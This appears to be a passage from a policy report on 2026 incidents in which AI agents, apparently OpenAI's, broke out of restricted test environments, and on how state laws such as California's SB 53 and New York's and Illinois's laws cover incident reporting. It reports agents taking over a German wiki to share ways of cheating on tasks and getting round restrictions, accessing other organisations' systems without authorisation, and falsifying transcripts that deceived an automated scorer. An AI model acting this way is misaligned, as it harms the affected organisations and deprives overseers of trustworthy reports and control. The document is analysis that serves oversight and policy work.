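Nine days later, on September 4, four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, published partial evidence of a wider pattern: OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers. Von Arx and Byrd had found the site in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* carries the accompanying Reuters investigation.

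The wiki, DSEwiki, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers found roughly 17,000 agent posts there, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. A third figure, about 18,000, covers all the sites the researchers examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The agents were working on timed web-research tasks in an environment that should have let them read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting round restrictions.

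Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the tasks here were not hacking exercises, so OpenAI could not explain the behaviour by saying that it had switched off the safeguards to measure how well its models hack.

The wiki's moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents responded by making backup copies. The moderator therefore saw that something was wrong more than two months before the public did. But a volunteer who finds thousands of odd pages has little way to tell whose software wrote them. The researchers had to infer the source from usernames such as "OpenAIResearcher", from server logs that pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and from repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers interpreted the evidence to mean that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down.

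Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four said that efforts inside the company to widen the investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation of the incident. It also argued that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report about it. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the activity out of that report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't report it separately.

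OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after publication and accepted that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It also admitted that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, and promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour within weeks. On the day of the first report, Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) had noted hints that many more wikis might be affected. Within five days researchers had counted at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

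The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and announced on October 5 that it had found unauthorised edits and millions of automated requests, which it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests in areas ordinary readers don't see. A few looked like attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

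Wikimedia thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI is reviewing the activity with the foundation but has not verified the link to the outage. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* quotes at length Wikimedia's complaint about how hard it was to investigate the activity and work out who was behind it. Few website owners have engineers like Wikimedia's, and a smaller one might never have learned where the traffic came from.

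The Australian case is less well documented. *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026), an article in the Turkish daily Sabah, reports that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted that the company had fallen short and apologised. The article also presents the link between the agents and the Wikimedia outage as settled, which Wikimedia did not, so its details need some caution.

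Two further incidents arose during tests that outsiders were running on OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access during a hacking exercise, while Irregular, a security company, had meant to block it but misconfigured its environment. OpenAI published an account of both incidents, and the institute published its own. In both cases an outside body had records of the test from the beginning, so OpenAI was never the only one that could have reported the incident.

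### What the delays measure

The delay between an incident and its disclosure has at least two parts, though people often quote a single figure. How long the developer takes to notice the incident depends on its monitoring, and how long it then takes to tell someone depends on its willingness or on the law.

| Interval | Days | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: June 27 alert to July 20 | 23 | Time from an alert about related activity to the discovery of the breach |
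| Hugging Face: access cut on July 13 to July 20 | 7 | How far the developer was behind the victim |
| Hugging Face: July 20 to July 21 | 1 | Time to publish once OpenAI had made the connection |
| Early message boards: about May 26 to August 5 | About 71 | Time from a first internal sighting to a public account |
| Medicare: June 18 to September 10 | 84 | Event to notification, with both parts combined |
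| Medicare: August to September 10 | 10 to 40 | Time to notify after OpenAI learned of the event |
| DSEwiki: May to September 4 | At least 96 | Time until outsiders exposed it |
| Wikimedia: May outage to October 5 | At least 127 | Time until the victim had investigated and published |

The 84-day delay for Medicare should be split into the time before OpenAI knew of the access and the time after. If OpenAI learned of it only in August, as it says, 44 to 74 of those days passed before it knew. A disclosure deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40 days. Shortening the earlier, longer part would require better monitoring or a duty to review old logs.

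The Hugging Face figures can mislead in the opposite direction. OpenAI published within a day of making the connection, which is a good record, but by then the victim had already published and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The less prominent events of May are a better test of what the company discloses when nobody outside is asking. Those took about ten weeks to become public, and did so as background to a scandal.

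### Which incidents would have stayed unknown

If Hugging Face had said nothing, OpenAI would probably still have discovered the breach, since its own alert of July 19 led to the stolen credentials. Whether it would have told the public is unclear. If OpenAI had said nothing, people would still have known that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and the server name in Hugging Face's records might eventually have led to OpenAI. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it highly fortunate that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because the hack is the only reason anyone outside knows about OpenAI's internal failures. "Only" may be too strong, given that employees were already talking to reporters by September, but the public did learn about the earlier trouble inside OpenAI, in May and June, because of the hack in July.

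The four accounts on other services would probably have stayed unknown as well. In two of them the agents only read data, which leaves an owner little to notice, and OpenAI promised to notify the services itself. The breaches of three organisations might also have stayed unknown, since Anthropic was the first to make them public. The same is probably true of the Medicare access, if the Australian authorities first heard of it through the September notice. Wikimedia's case became known only because the foundation heard about the other incidents and decided to look.

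The DSEwiki incident is the exception because it became public even though OpenAI had not disclosed it and the moderator had only cleaned up the wiki. The agents had written on an open website that kept its edit history, so the researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages. Agents that only read other people's sites leave no such record for outsiders to find.

A standard method for estimating hidden totals can't reliably show how many incidents remain undisclosed. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two searches for incidents each found ten and five were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20. The method requires that the searches don't influence each other and that every incident has a similar chance of being found in each. But each discovery in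 2026 prompted the next search, and a web search can't find an incident that left no public trace.

The searches also concentrated on OpenAI. Wikimedia looked mainly for agents that the company operated, because those were the ones in the news. OpenAI therefore dominates the list of known cases, but that does not show that its models misbehave more often than those of its rivals.

Developers could at least count the incidents they have found, but OpenAI has not published a count. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains in a follow-up letter that the company has not disclosed how many times in the past year an internally deployed model acted outside its authorised limits, or how many of those events it reported to anyone. OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its earlier reply, without describing or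 counting them. Even a full answer might be too low, because Sabah reports that OpenAI now spends more than half a million dollars a day on reviewing its logs, which suggests that the company doesn't yet know the number either.

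## What California requires, and what it leaves out

California requires developers to report certain incidents to a state office, but those reports do not necessarily supply the count that OpenAI has not published. The requirement comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Late in the bill's passage, lawmakers narrowed the definitions that determine what developers must report. Those definitions largely explain why the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

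### Who has to comply

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company therefore becomes one on the first day of a run that it intends to take past that threshold. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, doesn't require the company to tell anyone that a run has started, how large it will be or when it has finished.

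The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This test can miss a laboratory funded by investors. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion, spends most of it on a model above the threshold, and has not yet sold anything. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company with high revenue can't avoid these duties by training its models in a subsidiary without sales, because the parent's revenue counts.

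The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also criticised the revenue test, arguing in a joint letter that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small firms can build powerful models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators two days before the session ended, quotes the letter and a similar warning from the governor's expert group. The point is a good one, though the letter mostly asked for lighter duties.

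The definitions may also exclude models that are still being trained. The incident rules concern frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the rules don't cover anything a partly trained model does when its run has used only 6 × 10^25 operations so far, even though its maker is already a frontier developer. A court might read the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" together and decide that the rules do apply. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

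### What sets off each duty

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Having trained a frontier model, or begun to | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | Public |
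| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large frontier developers | The same release | At or before release | Public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
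| Urgent notice | All frontier developers | Discovery that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get round oversight. The state doesn't prescribe what the company must do about any of them, but a company that doesn't follow its own framework is breaking the law. SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A company can drop a commitment by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

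"Deploying" a model triggers the public report. This means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer could train a model, have a government institute test it and use it throughout the company for a year without publishing anything about it. If the company then abandoned the model, it would never have to publish a report. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

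The minimum disclosure is modest even at release. Every frontier developer must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. All of this can go in a system card. A developer also has considerable say over when a modified model needs a new report, because it sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough.

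The report does not have to include training compute, parameter count or anything about behaviour during training, unless that behaviour is part of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

SB 53 also leaves out training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used for training. A 2026 bill, AB 412, would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they trained on and give rights owners a way to find out whether theirs were included, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Neither measure covers how a model behaves.

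### What only the state receives

SB 53's requirement for summaries of risk from internal use reaches further into the period before release than any other part of the law. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internally used models public. Under the final version, summaries go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

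These summaries are harder to obtain than any other document the law creates. Like incident reports, they are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. The yearly statistics the office must compile do not cover them either. If a summary contained something alarming, only a few officials at the office, which mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, would be certain to see it.

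Trade associations objected even to this, calling the three-month schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal the files. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank that supports SB 53, argues that the filings will become a formality if companies submit them every quarter whether or not anything has changed and nobody at the office analyses them.

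An incident report can be very short. The office's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. The volunteer moderator of DSEwiki could in principle have filed a report in June if he had known whose software was writing the pages and that the office took such reports.

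Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, but the five-year rule means the full versions should still exist if the attorney general finds another way to obtain them.

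### False statements and fines

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban is useful because it applies to everything a company says on these subjects, including in blog posts and interviews. But it does not require a company to say anything, and it might not cover a misleading account of an accident that had little to do with mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

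Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. OpenAI reportedly spends more than $1 million on two days of reviewing its logs for further incidents. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The business groups still considered $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

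The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must publish the basic report, tell the state about critical incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking these rules. The start-up with $5 billion and no sales could ignore the incident rule without risking a penalty under this clause.

### Hugging Face and the four kinds of incident

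A developer has to report an event only if it is a critical safety incident. In outline, there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

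Only OpenAI can confirm that the models that broke into Hugging Face were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Assuming they were, three of the four definitions are fairly easy to rule out.

The rule on parameters does not apply here because nobody was hurt. Even if a foreign intelligence service copied every parameter of the most capable model in the world, the theft would not be reportable under this rule until somebody died or was injured. The drafters could have used broader wording, as they did in the chapter of SB 53 that protects employees, which also counts damage to property.

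The rule on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying. Its definition of that risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Both describe what happened at Hugging Face rather well. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards that sum. The more natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs, and the known damage to Hugging Face was far smaller. A lawyer could perhaps argue that a smaller harm is enough if it flows from a risk that might have produced a larger one.

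SB 53 does not define loss of control, so whether OpenAI lost control of its models is open to argument. John Lindsay, who works on strategic security at OpenAI, told legislators in August that the term has both technical and legal meanings, and that the answer depends on factors such as whether a model is still pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. The answer does not matter in this case, because the rule applies only when someone has died or been injured.

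The remaining kind of incident is deception, the only one that requires no harm. The agents' falsified transcripts could subvert monitoring, since a developer reads transcripts to learn what its models did. But SB 53 refers to deception "against the frontier developer to subvert" its controls or monitoring, which suggests that purpose matters, and the outside investigators concluded that the agents' main target was the automatic scorer, not people. Still, the scorer was OpenAI's own, and a company that can't trust its transcripts has a monitoring problem whatever its agents intended.

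### Was the hacking test an exempt evaluation?

An incident of deception is exempt if it occurs within an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". The nearest antecedent of that phrase is the use of deceptive techniques against the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. According to KQED, the models' instructions to hack did not include leaving the test environment.

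Two news reports describe the exemption as broader than it is in the statute. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The statutory exemption applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to produce that behaviour, so a death during a test would still be reportable.

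OpenAI could answer that the distinction between hacking and deceiving is artificial. Skilled intruders hide their tracks, so a company that turns off a model's safeguards and asks it to attack computers as hard as it can should expect it to hide some of its actions from the company too. On this view, the test was designed to elicit evasion as well as hacking. The argument has some force for what the agents did inside the exercise. It is weaker once they had spent days inside another company's production systems, which are hard to describe as part of the "context" of an evaluation.

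KQED describes a clearer example of an exempt test, from April 2026. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off system and contact them. Mythos succeeded, then went beyond the challenge by working out a route to the wider internet in several steps. The exemption applies less clearly to those extra steps than to the escape, which the researcher had asked for.

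Other incidents at OpenAI would be even harder to exempt. In May an agent tried to get around a block on internet access during a training run, which is not an evaluation. The agents that took over DSEwiki were doing web research and had not been told to attack anything. If OpenAI had to defend its silence about these incidents under SB 53, it would need to rely on the other conditions.

The last condition, that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, probably protects OpenAI. Lindsay gave legislators evidence both for and against such an increase. He called the incident a real-world example of AI enabling attackers to carry out whole attacks autonomously, which sounds like the kind of increased risk the law describes. But he also attributed it to an unusual combination of an improvised message channel, an exceptionally persistent internal model and reduced safeguards,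 and said that these conditions do not represent normal deployment. The difference from normal deployment matters less than it seems, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use inside the company as well as its release. The bigger obstacle is that the deception itself has to demonstrate the increase in risk, and a falsified transcript in a small experiment does little to show that an event causing 50 deaths has become more likely.

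Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services' homeland security division, testified on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the deception category, which can cover conduct that is not a cybersecurity incident. The finding about falsified transcripts became public on August 26, after Snow testified.

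The office is very likely right about the three kinds of incident that require harm. Its conclusion on deception is defensible but not obvious, and the reason for it will matter in later cases. If a hacking test counts as an exempt evaluation, developers can avoid this duty for much of what they see before release, because so much of that work is testing. If the conclusion rests instead on the level of risk, a case of more serious deception could still qualify.

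Even if the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report would not have been due until August 4, two weeks after the company had told the public. The report would also have been confidential. KQED also notes that California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked.

Anthropic's three breaches fit SB 53 even less well. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described them at the same hearing (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Anthropic found them by reviewing about 141,000 test logs after it heard about Hugging Face. An outside partner had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no access, and Claude attacked real organisations whose names closely resembled those of the fictional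 targets. Nobody was hurt, and by her account Claude had not broken out of anything, so there was no obvious deception to report. One of the models was not a frontier model, and Guru asked whether the threshold should be lower now that less capable models were doing dangerous things.

### The August hearing and the attorney general

Two Assembly committees had arranged the August 10 hearing before the incidents became news. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, used it to question whether SB 53 was working. She said it was no secret when the law passed that no company had met its thresholds, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. She may well have meant the threshold of 10^26 operations, since she then raised the definition of a reportable incident as a second problem.

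If she meant training compute, her doubt is hard to settle from outside the companies. They publish frameworks and system cards, but they did so before the law existed, so publication is weak evidence that they are complying with it. OpenAI and Anthropic give no training compute figure for their newest models where one would expect it. A legislator who wants to know whether a particular model is covered would have to ask the company, and SB 53 does not require the company to answer.

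Her second complaint was that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn, because a cyberattack could be very serious and still cause less than a billion dollars of damage. She asked who should be liable when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lindsay replied that he was not a policy expert and could not say that day how the law would classify the Hugging Face incident, but offered to follow up once OpenAI finished its investigation. By then OpenAI had known about the break-in for three weeks, longer than SB 53 gives a developer to decide whether it must report an incident.

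The deception category is easy to overlook. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the committee staff's background paper for the hearing, says that companies must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not mention deception of the developer, the only part of the definition that might have applied to the case under discussion.

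Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, Mission Local reported in September. He can use SB 53 without showing that the incident was reportable, because a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI's framework has to describe how the company identifies critical incidents and how it manages models that get round oversight during internal use. Staff had noticed the agents' message board in June and let the evaluation continue. An investigator could check whether the staff followed the framework, a question the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine. Bonta could also rely on laws unrelated to AI.

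### The case for a narrow law

SB 53 is narrow because its supporters needed it to pass. According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers made several late changes to address opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of critical incident to those that result in harm, which helps explain why "death or bodily injury" recurs in the final definition. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong and that he had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

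Defenders of the disclosure law have better arguments than political necessity. Reason Foundation argues that nobody yet agrees on how to measure dangerous AI behaviour, so legislators who impose technical rules now will probably choose the wrong ones. A disclosure law leaves companies free to experiment and gives the state the information it needs to write better rules later. It can also follow national and international standards, so developers don't have to satisfy different rules in every state.

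Anthropic supported the bill in 2025 for a more commercial reason. It said that it and several rivals already published frameworks and system cards, but that competition would give each a growing incentive to disclose less. A legal minimum protects companies that disclose from competitors that would prefer not to disclose. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

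There is also a practical case for a high reporting threshold. Models in training constantly misbehave in small ways, such as guessing a password, and an emergency agency that received a notice about each instance would soon stop reading them. The business groups added that a company often doesn't know the important facts within 15 days. SB 53 partly meets that objection by letting developers amend their reports, though the first report must still meet the deadline.

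Events in the summer of 2026 weakened one part of this case. Reason Foundation wrote in 2025 that SB 53 would use developers' reports to base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The Hugging Face attack clearly demonstrated a risk, though it killed no one. By the state's own reading, the law did not require that the attack be reported. California learned the details from the victim, from OpenAI's voluntary statements and from investigators whom OpenAI had invited. The argument against technical mandates still holds, since a state could lower its reporting threshold without telling developers how to build a model.

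Reason Foundation doubts that the compute threshold will last. It cites evidence that training becomes twice as efficient roughly every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency would double three times in four years, and a developer could then match the capability of today's 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold.

### The first official reports

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, whether the Legislature should change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which they mostly can't at present. Newsom's spokesperson defended the law to Mission Local by saying it was designed to be updated. But the department's task does not include the definition of a critical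 safety incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face case.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom separately ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16, including a wider duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the Hugging Face attack as the example of what the new definition should include. The recommendations would not bind developers, and the Legislature would have to change the statute.

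The privacy committee scheduled an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for October 27. The next day, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers had questioned AI executives and outside experts at a committee hearing.

Each year from January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Because so few companies develop frontier models, officials may have to leave out a good deal to keep readers from identifying a company. They must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

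The first incident report will cover 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face and several other organisations. The office interprets the law as not requiring the report to include any of the break-ins that Mission Local asked about. A low incident count would therefore be weak evidence of how safely the companies behaved. A count above zero would be more informative, because it would mean that a developer or a member of the public had reported something the office considered serious enough to count.

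## New York, Illinois and the auditing of what developers report

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Their laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using "the same core regulatory template". The two newer laws set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and require large developers to register with the state. Illinois also requires regular outside audits of developers' compliance, which California's lawmakers dropped from SB 53.

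### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her memorandum on the bill, she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On March 27, 2026, she signed a rewrite that brings the act close to California's law. The original would have let the state's attorney general read unredacted copies of developers' safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the rewrite gives no official that right.

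The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a San Francisco developer with customers in New York has to comply. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

Incident reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The state opened a registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register. They must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years or when something material changes, and share the cost of running the office.

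A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would deal with companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the act allows a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford. DIGIT must also publish the names of registered companies. California has no such list, which is partly why legislators there could not tell whom SB 53 covers.

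DIGIT has more discretion than California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer in California can set its own reasonable schedule for summarising the risks from internal use, but in New York it must do so every three months unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines. DIGIT may share the summaries with other public bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

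The office can also write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, provided they serve safety and transparency, including for information that emerges after a critical incident. In California, the Legislature would have to amend the statute to add such requirements. DIGIT could perhaps use this power to make developers report near misses, although a company might argue in court that such a rule would override the New York legislature's narrow definition.

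New York doesn't require audits. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. But the act doesn't give the centre or DIGIT a right to inspect a developer's logs or unreleased models. The centre can test a released model as any customer can, but it will need the developer's permission for anything else.

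### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Under the law, developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

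| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who owes the heavier duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds: three require harm, one covers deception of the developer | Same | Same |
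| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
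| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

In New York and Illinois, as in California, only large developers risk these penalties for failing to report an incident.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York and California require identical frameworks. New York's wording differs a little from Illinois's. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while one in Illinois need only describe how it "approaches" each topic. Since a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, a more detailed description gives the state more to enforce.

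### Unfinished models and break-ins that injure nobody

Neither New York nor Illinois explicitly requires a developer to announce a training run. Whether their incident rules cover a model still in training depends on how much computation it has used, because both laws repeat California's wording, which requires an incident to involve a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

The hypothetical model described earlier used 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and another 1.5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. It crossed the threshold after 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, two-thirds of the way through that stage. If the model deceived its developer's monitors before that point, the rules, read literally, would not cover the incident. The same deception after that point might be reportable, unless the developer successfully argued that a model "was trained" only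 once training had finished.

The gap is smaller for larger models. A model that uses 5 × 10^26 operations in pretraining crosses the threshold a fifth of the way through, long before it starts practising tasks as an agent. The rules are therefore most likely to miss unfinished models that end up only just above the threshold.

Registration might give the states another way to learn about training runs. Both laws let the responsible office decide what information a registration statement must contain, and both require a developer to renew the statement after a material change. If DIGIT required companies to list every run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, a new run would arguably be a material change. The other items on the statement are addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could object that the legislature intended the statement to cover only basic company details.

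An intrusion that injured nobody would probably fall outside both laws, as the Hugging Face attack did in California, though one that did more than $1 billion in property damage could still count as harm from a catastrophic risk. A smaller one would most likely be reportable, if at all, under the rule on deception, which has the same disputed limits as in California. The shorter deadline of 72 hours doesn't change which incidents must be reported. It would have made a difference when the agents accessed the Australian Medicare portal, since OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to notify anyone after it learned of the access, but only if the access met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a website isn't enough on its own in New York or Illinois.

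The rule for when the 72 hours start is more useful, because a developer can't postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. The period also starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. But neither law settles whose knowledge counts, which was the difficulty with OpenAI's message board in June. A company with poor internal communication could argue that it had not yet "learned" what its on-call staff knew.

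### What an Illinois audit involves

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. How independent the verification will be depends on the details of the requirement.

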